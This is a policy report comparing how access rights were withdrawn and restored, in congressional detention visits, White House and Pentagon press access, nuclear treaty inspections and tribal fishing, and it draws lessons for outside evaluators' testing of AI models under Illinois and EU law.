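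Cobb rejected the funding argument on the facts. Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026) quotes her finding that the annual budget paid for various offices and employees who had worked on the policy, and there was evidence that it had also paid for enforcement. The argument might have worked if the department had kept its accounts more carefully. Cobb also refused to forbid future notice rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Must Allow Lawmaker Surprise Visits at Detention Centers*.

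Congress can pass a rider quickly by attaching it to a spending bill it has to pass anyway, but the rider then limits only the money it covers and expires with the budget. If Congress used one to protect access for AI evaluators, an agency could get around it by finding other money or waiting for a lapse in funding.

#### Who may sue

The government's best argument concerns standing, the rule that a federal court will hear a case only if the person bringing it has suffered a concrete injury of their own. Judge Neomi Rao set out the argument on 8 May 2026, when a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend Cobb's ruling during the appeal. She agreed with the refusal but thought the government was very likely to win in the end.

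Rao reasoned that members who inspect a detention site use a power that belongs to Congress as a whole, so an obstructed visit injures the institution and an individual member can't sue over it. She argued that Congress can't change this by giving each member a personal right in a statute. She relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that six members lacked standing to challenge a law on presidential vetoes, even though that law expressly allowed members to sue. Rao also doubted that the rider created any right of entry, since it only restricts spending.

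Cobb had held that the rider gives each member an individual right to visit without notice. Her reasoning followed a D.C. Circuit decision that the Supreme Court later vacated, which weakens it. Her view still has some merit, because the members in *Raines* complained that the law made their votes count for less, whereas ICE turned particular members away at the gate.

The Justice Department has asked the appeals court to dismiss the case for lack of standing (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asks Appeals Court To Toss ICE Facility Access Case*), and the court has scheduled argument for 3 November. If the department wins on standing, the rider will remain law, but ICE will be able to ignore it unless someone else can sue. The House as a body might be able to sue, and it will have a Democratic majority after January.

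An AI testing law could run into the same difficulty if it gave the right of access to members of Congress or committee staff. It would be safer to give the right to people who would suffer a loss of their own if access were refused, such as an evaluator with a contract or anyone who requests a test report from an agency. Courts readily hear FOIA cases because the law entitles the requester to the record.

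The government lost the May ruling because it had too little evidence of harm. It cited one security incident, which involved the mayor of Newark and had no clear link to the lack of notice. The members had sworn accounts of many visits without a week's notice since 2019, all without incident. A record of trouble-free access can therefore help people defend that access in court. Few AI evaluators could produce such a record, because the terms and dates of their access are mostly secret.

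#### Visits without conversations

Members can again visit ICE offices, hold rooms and detention centres without notice because of the March order, according to ICE's website, as quoted by Law & Crime. But in May ICE issued a rule requiring members to name the detainees they want to speak to at least two business days ahead and supply a signed consent form from each. Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats ask new ICE director to roll back policy* (2026) explains that detainees used to sign a sheet or simply start talking to members on a tour. ICE called the growing number of visits a burden. The department has said that lawmakers can still speak with detainees.

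A member who arrives unannounced can therefore look at the building but can't freely ask the people in it how the staff treat them. The rider protects entry "for the purpose of conducting oversight", which leaves room to argue about whether an inspection without interviews is enough. A developer could similarly weaken a 14-day testing right by capping the number of questions testers can ask.

### Press passes and the right to a fair procedure

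A Justice Department lawyer told a court in September 2026 that access to the White House was "a privilege, not a right", according to Associated Press' *3 US news outlets return to White House*. American courts have long held that even such a privilege comes with some protection. The leading case is *Sherrill v. Knight* (1977). Robert Sherrill, a reporter for The Nation, applied for a White House press pass in 1966, and officials refused it without explanation. Years later he learned through a FOIA request that they considered him a security risk because of an arrest for assault in Florida (Schroeder 2026, *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access*).

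The D.C. Circuit held that once the White House had opened its press facilities to journalists in general, it could not refuse one of them arbitrarily, though the court did not require it to admit journalists at all. When the White House refuses a journalist, it must give notice, a chance to rebut the reasons, and a written decision. Judges relied on this rule to restore the passes of CNN's Jim Acosta in 2018 and Playboy's Brian Karem in 2019.

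#### The ban of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House, calling them "fake news". The ban covered more than 70 journalists. The administration later argued that the outlets' reporting threatened national security, citing stories about a leak investigation, the construction of a bunker and the funding of a new ballroom. Early on 24 September Judge Timothy Kelly ordered officials to restore the journalists' passes. According to The Korea Times' *CNN, MS NOW and Politico back at White House* (2026), he found the standard in the White House's letters to the outlets "so vague it hardly does the trick". The journalists returned that afternoon, six days after the ban.

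Kelly, whom Trump had appointed, issued a longer-lasting order on 13 October, having found that the ban probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the right to a fair procedure. KJZZ's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now* (2026) reports that he relied heavily on Trump's posts, which made plain that the president disliked the coverage. The outlets would have had a much harder case against an official who kept quiet about the motive. The government appealed on 14 October.

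The White House then kept the three outlets out of the press pool, the small group that follows the president into spaces such as the Oval Office and Air Force One and shares its reports with the rest of the press. TheWrap's *White House Again Bars CNN From Press Pool* reports that by late October CNN had missed six scheduled trips on Air Force One and Politico two. When CNN's next turn to film for the television networks came in early November, the White House scheduled no television pool. At a hearing on 2 December, the outlets asked Kelly for access to these spaces. According to IBTimes UK's *'Severe Retaliation'*, he said that the spaces hold far fewer people and that the public would still get the pictures whoever was in the pool. He did not rule that day.

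After the White House banned CNN from the video pool, the other four television networks tried to apply pressure by no longer taking part, and no major American network showed live coverage of the Chinese leader's visit on 24 September. On 9 October the Justice Department announced an antitrust investigation into the networks. AI evaluators might also risk an antitrust investigation if they jointly refused to test for a developer that had excluded one of them.

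#### The Associated Press and the pool

The Associated Press (AP) has been fighting over the press pool for much longer. On 11 February 2025 the White House told it that it would lose access to the Oval Office, Air Force One and other small spaces unless it called the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Associated Press v. Budowich*). The AP sued, and on 8 April Judge Trevor McFadden ordered the White House to restore the agency's access.

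The White House responded by rewriting the rules on how news agencies take turns in the pool. McFadden declined to enforce his order further, though he suggested that a continued pattern of excluding the AP could raise legal concerns, according to Straight Arrow News' *Judge won’t enforce Oval Office access for the AP*. On 6 June 2025 the D.C. Circuit suspended most of his order in *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025). The suspension did not cover the East Room, a large hall usually open to a wider group of journalists. The full court later refused to reconsider the suspension. The court had still not issued a final ruling on the appeal in early December 2026, almost 22 months after the exclusion began.

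McFadden's opinion (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) helps explain the difference between the AP's case and CNN's. It describes a press corps of more than 1,000 people, most of whom hold passes, and a much smaller press pool. The *Sherrill* procedure protects the passes, but no settled rule protects a place in the pool, which the administration treats as an invitation from the president.

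#### The Pentagon's escorts

In October 2025 the Defense Department required reporters to accept new restrictions to keep their Pentagon passes. Most large outlets refused. The New York Times sued, and on 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman struck down parts of the policy as unconstitutional. The department issued a replacement on the next business day. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Lets Pentagon Require That Journalists Be Escorted While in Pentagon* (2026) reports that under the new policy reporters could enter for five approved purposes, needed an escort everywhere, and lost their workspace in the building.

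Friedman ruled on 9 April that this violated his order, but the D.C. Circuit let the escorts continue while the government appealed. According to CBS News' *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule*, two of the three judges wrote that "an agency may respond to an adverse ruling by adopting a revised policy". The third, J. Michelle Childs, thought reporters could hardly verify sources "with an escort looming over their shoulders".

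The Times sued again over the escorts, and Friedman blocked them on 30 June. In July another panel, again by two votes to one, let the escorts resume. The majority's reason, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, was that the Times had not disputed that the rule applied to all reporters equally. Judge Bradley Garcia objected that a policy meant as retaliation shouldn't escape scrutiny "simply because it is broadly and evenly applied". At the appeal hearing on 16 November, one judge accused the department of having "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing", according to Dreid (2026), in *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*.

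The majority's reasoning matters for anyone who holds access as an administrative privilege. If CAISI let three outside evaluators join its tests and then excluded the one that had criticised the government, that evaluator would have a decent argument from *Sherrill* and the First Amendment. The argument would be much weaker if CAISI excluded all three or made them all work under supervision. These constitutional rules bind only the government, so they would not help an evaluator that a private developer dropped of its own accord.

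### Comparing the cases

The table counts each gap from the day access ended, or the day the new restriction began, to the first effective restoration.

| Access, and who granted it | Who withdrew it, and the stated reason | What restored it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocking (Librarian of Congress) | The Librarian, because unlocked phones were easy to buy | A statute | About 18 months for new phones |
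| Animal inspection records (Agriculture Department) | The department, for privacy and litigation reasons | A clause in a spending law | Three years for many records |
| White House visitor logs (President Obama) | Trump's White House, for security and privacy | A new president | Four years |
| Social media data (Twitter, Meta) | The companies, citing abuse or a poor tool | An EU law, then a fine on X | Six months to the legal duty for Twitter; over two years of disputed compliance |
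| Surprise visits to detention sites (Congress) | ICE, to allocate staff and keep visits safe | Court orders | About six months, then up to eight weeks |
| White House passes (White House) | Trump, over coverage and later national security | A court order | Six days |
| AP's place in the pool (White House) | The White House, over the name of a gulf | Nothing yet, apart from the East Room | Almost 22 months so far |
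| Unescorted access to the Pentagon (Defense Department) | The department, for security | Nothing lasting | Over eight months so far |

The courts restored access sooner than Congress did, but officials found court orders easier to work around. After losing in court, the Defense Department replaced its policy in one business day, and DHS did so in 22 days. Congress took between 18 months and three years, but it specified exactly what officials had to restore, which left them less to reinterpret. The exception is the detention rider, which restricted spending without stating a right.

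Journalists who regain access after six days have missed some news but can cover the next event. An AI evaluator shut out for six days would lose nearly half of a 14-day testing window, and perhaps all of a shorter one. To protect the evaluator, a court would have to rule within hours or order the developer to wait.

The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of access that CNN, MS NOW and Politico lost in September 2026, their passes and their places in the pool. The president, the judge and the alleged motive were the same in both cases. The outlets recovered their passes, which a 1977 precedent protected, in six days, but were still fighting for their pool places after ten weeks. This is fairly good evidence that an established legal rule speeds up restoration, though the government also has a better reason to choose who enters the Oval Office, which is a much smaller room.

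These cases can't show how often officials withdraw access, or how often people get it back. They are here because somebody fought the withdrawal and the dispute was recorded in a statute, a lawsuit or a news story. Suppose officials withdraw 100 arrangements and later restore 20. If half of the restored cases become well known but only one in 20 of the others does, a researcher will find 10 restored cases and 4 unrestored ones. The apparent restoration rate would be 71%, when the true rate is 20%.

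The cases also leave out arrangements that nobody has withdrawn, so they cannot be used to estimate a yearly risk of withdrawal, as a survival study would. An average gap would also be misleading while the AP and Pentagon disputes continue. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list every access arrangement of one kind in advance, such as every federal press credential scheme in 2010, and follow each one whether or not anybody complained.

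## Inspection and access rights under treaties

Unlike people who lost access under domestic law, treaty inspectors can rarely turn to a court or legislature with power over whoever shut them out. Their formal right is stronger than a press pass because a state has accepted it under international law, but they can enter a site only if the government that controls the territory lets them in.

### How a treaty gives access and how a state leaves

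An inspection treaty usually specifies which sites inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give, how often they may come and what they may measure. The duty to admit inspectors falls on the state, so if a private company owns the site, the government needs authority under domestic law to make the company let them in. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress did not pass the law needed to inspect private American plants until October 1998, and inspectors did not start visiting them until 2000. A treaty on AI models would depend on such a law even more, because companies own nearly all the models.

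Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to leave a treaty follows the treaty's exit clause. If there is no clause, the state can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, requires a departing state to give three months' notice and explain the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. Formal exits are rare, about one for every 130 ratifications by Helfer's count. A state can more easily remain a party and stop cooperating.

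In the United States, Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute. The Constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes supreme law, and the Supreme Court held in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) that the later one applies when they conflict. But courts assume that Congress didn't intend to break a treaty unless it said so clearly. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization. A federal judge refused to apply it to the group's UN mission in New York because he found no clear sign that Congress meant to override the agreement under which the United States hosts the UN.

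A statute that overrides a treaty changes only what American courts and officials will do. The country still owes the duty to the other parties, and they can complain of a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets any party demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another country, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. But the 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse if the inspection might threaten national security. A president who did so would break the treaty while obeying American law. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody has found out what would happen if a president refused one.

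In the United States, a treaty is in one respect less secure than a statute, because presidents have usually withdrawn from treaties without Congress but need Congress to repeal a law. When senators sued over President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case. A promise of access for foreign testers would therefore be safer if Congress also wrote it into a statute.

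### Nuclear inspectors in Iran

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 15 May 1974. It requires Iran to declare its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check that no material is missing. These inspections are compulsory for as long as Iran belongs to the NPT.

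A safeguards agreement mainly covers what the state declares, so inspectors can miss what it hides. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice. States choose whether to join it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 as part of a nuclear deal.

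Iran had reached that deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and gave inspectors access that the NPT did not require, including to the workshops that made its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). The deal also set a timetable for disputes about undeclared sites. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access, a joint commission then had seven days to vote on a solution, and Iran had three days to carry it out. The process could take up to 24 days, which is far quicker than an international court but longer than a 14-day testing window.

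The UN Security Council endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, but none of the governments signed it, and President Obama treated it as a political commitment that did not need the Senate's consent. President Trump could therefore leave it without notice, which he did on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

Inspectors kept their extra access for almost three years because Iran went on applying the Additional Protocol, presumably hoping that the other governments would make up for the American sanctions. In December 2020, days after the assassination of Iran's leading nuclear scientist, its parliament passed a statute ending the extra access unless sanctions were lifted. The government stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

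In the same month that Iran dropped its voluntary commitments, it also stopped following a rule that requires it to send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The IAEA considers this rule a legal obligation and reports that Iran is the only country under full safeguards with significant nuclear activities that does not apply it.

The compulsory inspections continued until June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that no circumstances could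 suspend the agreement.

Inspectors regained partial access. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). They had not visited the bombed sites. On 20 November the board passed a resolution telling Iran to comply "fully and without qualification" (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day, 72 days after signing it.

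In February 2026 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and conflicted with Iran's essential security. Bomb damage could explain why inspectors can't enter a wrecked building, but it doesn't explain the rest of Iran's conduct. For example, the IAEA had offered to examine the design of a new enrichment plant at an office in Tehran, but months later it still did not know exactly where the plant was.

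Inspections stopped completely after American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February. They resumed in early June, but only at the Bushehr power plant. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the agency had no access to any of the others, including ten that the 2025 strikes had left untouched. Iran's mission to the agency has argued that information from inspectors could help an enemy choose targets, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial that rejects the argument. The worry isn't absurd for a country that has been bombed twice in nine months, and it applies to intact sites as much as damaged ones. But the safeguards agreement does not let Iran close the sites for that reason.

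Later in June the two sides in the war signed a memorandum on ending it, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). The inspections got no further than Bushehr. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action.

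In November the agency suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" and repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Bushehr was still the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. At the end of the month Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

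Before the first strikes, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran can say for certain where all of it is. The agency watches some sites by satellite and has seen vehicles at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. AI testers would not have even this evidence, because satellites cannot photograph a model on a company's servers.

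A change of government can also restore access under a treaty, as it did in Syria. In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir ez-Zor that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors visit once, in 2008, and then refused to let them return. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, without effect. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government gave the agency information and access to the site. Grossi called this historic progress and said the findings matched the agency's view that Syria had been building an undeclared reactor, according to the Turkish news report *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'daki nükleer tesislerin durumu hakkında bilgi sahibi olmadıklarını söyledi*. Syria's legal duty had remained in force throughout, so the new government didn't need to negotiate a new agreement first.

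### North Korea, 1994 to 2009

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Within a year it had refused to open two suspicious sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors take the samples they needed. In June it withdrew from the IAEA and said the inspectors would have to leave. Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and persuaded Kim Il Sung to let them stay. In October, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let inspectors monitor the freeze in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors.

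That arrangement lasted until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and it and its partners stopped supplying oil. North Korea then removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. Ten days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT at once, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The treaty's members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

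The inspectors returned in July 2007, after six-country talks produced another deal to exchange oil for a shutdown. In September 2008 North Korea barred them from its reprocessing plant because the United States had not yet removed it from a list of states that sponsor terrorism. It let them back in October, after the United States did so. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch, and they have not returned.

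The binding safeguards agreement gave inspectors less than a year of normal access, while the Agreed Framework, a political document, kept them at Yongbyon for eight years. The inspectors at Yongbyon were mostly checking that closed buildings stayed closed and could not search for the uranium programme elsewhere, so their longer stay does not show that informal deals work better. But North Korea's willingness to admit inspectors depended on what it got in return and hardly at all on the legal form of its promise.

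### New START and Open Skies

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 5 February 2011. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, some of them to count the warheads on a missile the inspectors had picked. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in the first nine years. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when relations were already bad.

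The United States and Russia paused inspections under New START in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 the new Biden administration agreed to extend the treaty for five years, two days before it would have expired, but inspections did not resume. The administration tried to restart them in August 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Russia closed its sites, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions would stop its own inspectors from reaching American bases. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid, then began withholding data of its own. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, having gone almost six of its 15 years without an on-site inspection.

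The inspections therefore ended with a pause that neither side objected to. Restarting them required both governments to agree on a time, and when one wanted to resume, the other did not. An AI treaty that allowed a pause, perhaps for a security scare, would need to set a date for access to resume automatically.

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let its members fly unarmed planes over each other's territory at short notice and share the photographs. They made more than 1,500 flights. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and the Trump administration cited these violations when it gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020. A law passed in December 2019 required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving that notice. The administration did not wait the 120 days, and the Justice Department later advised that the requirement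 was unconstitutional.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020, less than three weeks after Trump lost the election. Biden, who had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, decided in 2021 not to rejoin. Russia left that December. The treaty remains in force among its other members, but they can no longer use it to fly over the United States or Russia, which have by far the most nuclear weapons.

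### Fishing rights in the Pacific Northwest

In 1854 and 1855 Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, negotiated treaties in which Native American tribes gave up most of their land. The tribes kept the right to fish at their "usual and accustomed" places "in common with all citizens of the Territory". This was a right of access, because many of those places were now on other people's land.

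The treaties stayed in force, but for more than a century the tribes often could not use them. Landowners fenced off the riverbanks, and commercial boats caught the salmon at sea before the fish reached the rivers. In 1905 the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not shut tribal members out of a fishing place on the Columbia River. But state officials kept arresting tribal fishermen who broke state fishing rules, and by the early 1970s the tribes were taking only a few per cent of the catch.

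In 1970 the federal government sued the state of Washington on the tribes' behalf. In *United States v. Washington* (1974), Judge George Boldt held that "in common with" entitled the tribes to up to half of the harvestable fish passing their traditional places, and that they could help manage the fishery. Many state officials and non-Native fishermen refused to accept this. State courts blocked the state's fisheries department from carrying out the ruling, and Boldt took over regulating much of the fishery himself. The Supreme Court upheld the main points in 1979, and within about a decade of Boldt's decision the tribes were taking roughly half the catch.

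Courts have since had to decide how much the right includes. A share of the fish is of little use if roads stop salmon from reaching the rivers. In 2018 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left in place an order for Washington State to replace many of the pipes that carry streams under its roads and block salmon.

The tribes had several advantages that foreign inspectors lack. Their treaties are federal law, which overrides state law, so a federal judge could order Washington State's officials to obey. The tribes had a lasting interest in the fish, and the federal government was willing to sue for them. The court could also supervise compliance for decades. Even so, Congress could have ended the right with a later statute. In 1977 a congressman from Washington State introduced a bill to abolish all treaties with the tribes, but it failed.

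### Why treaty access failed

The table gives the main cause of each failure. Some failures had more than one cause, and the order of events matters because a change of government can start a dispute that ends access years later.

| Access | What mainly ended or blocked it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections under the 2015 Iran deal | A change of government in the United States, then a quarrel over sanctions | Ended in February 2021 |
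| Compulsory inspections in Iran | A quarrel that became a war | Only one site open |
| Inspections in North Korea | Quarrels over aid, sanctions and a secret programme | None since 2009 |
| New START inspections | A pandemic, then a quarrel over Ukraine | Treaty expired |
| Open Skies flights over the United States and Russia | A change of government in the United States, with a quarrel over Russian restrictions | Both countries have left |
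| Syria's Deir ez-Zor site | Non-enforcement of a duty that Syria ignored | Opened by a new government |
| Tribal fishing | Non-enforcement against a state and its citizens | Enforced since 1974 |

Disputes between states did the most damage to inspection and access rights under treaties, which weakens the case that a treaty would protect foreign testers if their government and Washington were in a dispute.

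But the treaties held up better under ordinary hostility than this list suggests. American inspectors visited Russian missile bases for six years after the annexation of Crimea, and Iran kept up its extra inspections for almost three years after the United States broke the deal. Access mostly failed when a dispute reached war or came close to it, or when one side no longer gained from the exchange. The cases are also a poor sample, because successes get little attention. The IAEA applies safeguards in more than 180 countries, and disputes on this scale are rare.

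Non-enforcement took the longest to correct, about 17 years in Syria and more than a century in Washington state. Nobody had formally ended the right in either place, so a new government or a judge could revive it without a new agreement. An expired treaty like New START cannot be revived that way.

### Treaties on AI

No treaty in force gives outsiders a right to test AI models before release or inspect a developer's safety records. The US-UK memorandum on testing is not a treaty and creates no such right.

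The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the nearest thing to a general AI treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counts 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them Council member states. The Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not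 take effect before April 2027.

The Council of Europe's (2024) convention would still not give evaluators the access they want. It does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exempts most of the period in which pre-release testing takes place. The convention asks parties to require testing before a system's first use, where appropriate, but it does not say that outsiders must do the testing. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

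The convention also requires each party to address the risks that private companies create, but lets it choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would act through its own AI Act, so its ratification gives outsiders little that EU law did not already provide.

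The convention has no inspectors either. Each party must set up an independent domestic body with the powers and expertise to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these bodies oversee the obligations as each party has implemented them in its own legal system. A British body could therefore examine how Britain applied the convention but would gain no right to see a model in California. Governments would settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they chose, and neither side could insist on going to court.

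Some trade agreements can limit outside access. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each government to demand access to a company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling its software in the country. Regulators and courts may still ask for the code in a specific investigation or inspection. Britain and Japan agreed on similar terms in 2020. Black-box testing would probably not breach such clauses, because testers never see the code. It is less clear whether white-box access would, because the agreements predate frontier models and do not specify whether a model's weights count as source code. A country that wanted routine white-box testing of every foreign model before sale might have to rely on the exception for inspections, and a developer that objected could ask its own government to bring a trade dispute.

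## AI statutes that require outside access

Two statutes require AI developers to open their models or records to outsiders, but no treaty does. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028, and the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model itself since August 2026. Neither law has much of a record yet. Legislators and the Trump administration have delayed, rewritten or attacked several AI statutes since 2025, so there is more evidence on whether such laws last.

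### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies in full to frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois largely copied California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires a yearly audit.

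The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires such a company to hire a third party every year from 1 January 2028 to audit its compliance with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

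The company writes the framework, so the auditor mostly checks the company against its own rules. If a framework gives outside evaluators 14 days with each model, the auditor should check that they got 14 days. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum for that use, and the auditor doesn't have to test any model. During the debate, the technology industry group TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That seems overstated for a check against a company's own text, though the auditor must still judge whether the company has "substantially complied". Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

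The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The text does not mention access to staff or computer systems. An auditor who wanted to interview engineers could point out that the report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, which would be hard to do from documents alone. The auditor would have a weaker case for running a model.

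The company may also impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It can restrict note-taking and copying, and insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. The text doesn't require these restrictions to be proportionate. The report has to describe what information the auditor reviewed, so an attentive reader might notice if the audit was very limited, unless the company has redacted that part.

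Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the company picks and pays the auditor, which is why Bullock expects auditors to compete on leniency. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify at first, because financial auditors tend to lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers tend to lack experience with formal audits. A small pool would give companies fewer lenient auditors to choose from, but it would also leave each auditor dependent on a handful of clients.

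### Who can enforce the Illinois law

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue over a missed audit, so neither the auditors nor the public could sue if a future attorney general lost interest. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The punishable acts include failing to have the audit done, but not refusing the auditor a particular document. To punish a refusal, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the document was not the audit the law requires. Companies must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the attorney general has a right to see only the redacted version. To see the rest, the office would probably need to use its ordinary investigative powers. The drafters seem to have expected this to happen sometimes, because they exempted any unredacted reports the state holds from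 freedom of information requests.

Funding is less of a weakness. Large frontier developers must register with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027 and share the cost of administering the law, so a hostile legislature could not easily hinder the agency's work by cutting its budget.

The law also lets the agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires comparable incident reports and independent audits. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and if it breaks that rule, it violates the Illinois law. Nothing federal seems to qualify yet, since the White House accord is a set of company promises and the June order is voluntary.

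This clause could make outside access more durable. If a later president weakened the federal rule, the agency would have to update its list, and Illinois's own requirements would presumably apply again. If the rule stayed but federal officials ignored it, the Illinois attorney general could still enforce it. Neither would hold if Congress had displaced the Illinois law.

### The European Commission's powers

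The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) explains.

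The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It normally begins by asking a provider for documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through the provider's servers or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to the model. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

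The Commission's powers are stronger than Illinois's in most respects. The Commission chooses the inspectors, who can examine the model as well as the paperwork. If a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue refused all access, Illinois could fine it $1 million for its first missed audit, while the Commission could fine it up to $300 million.

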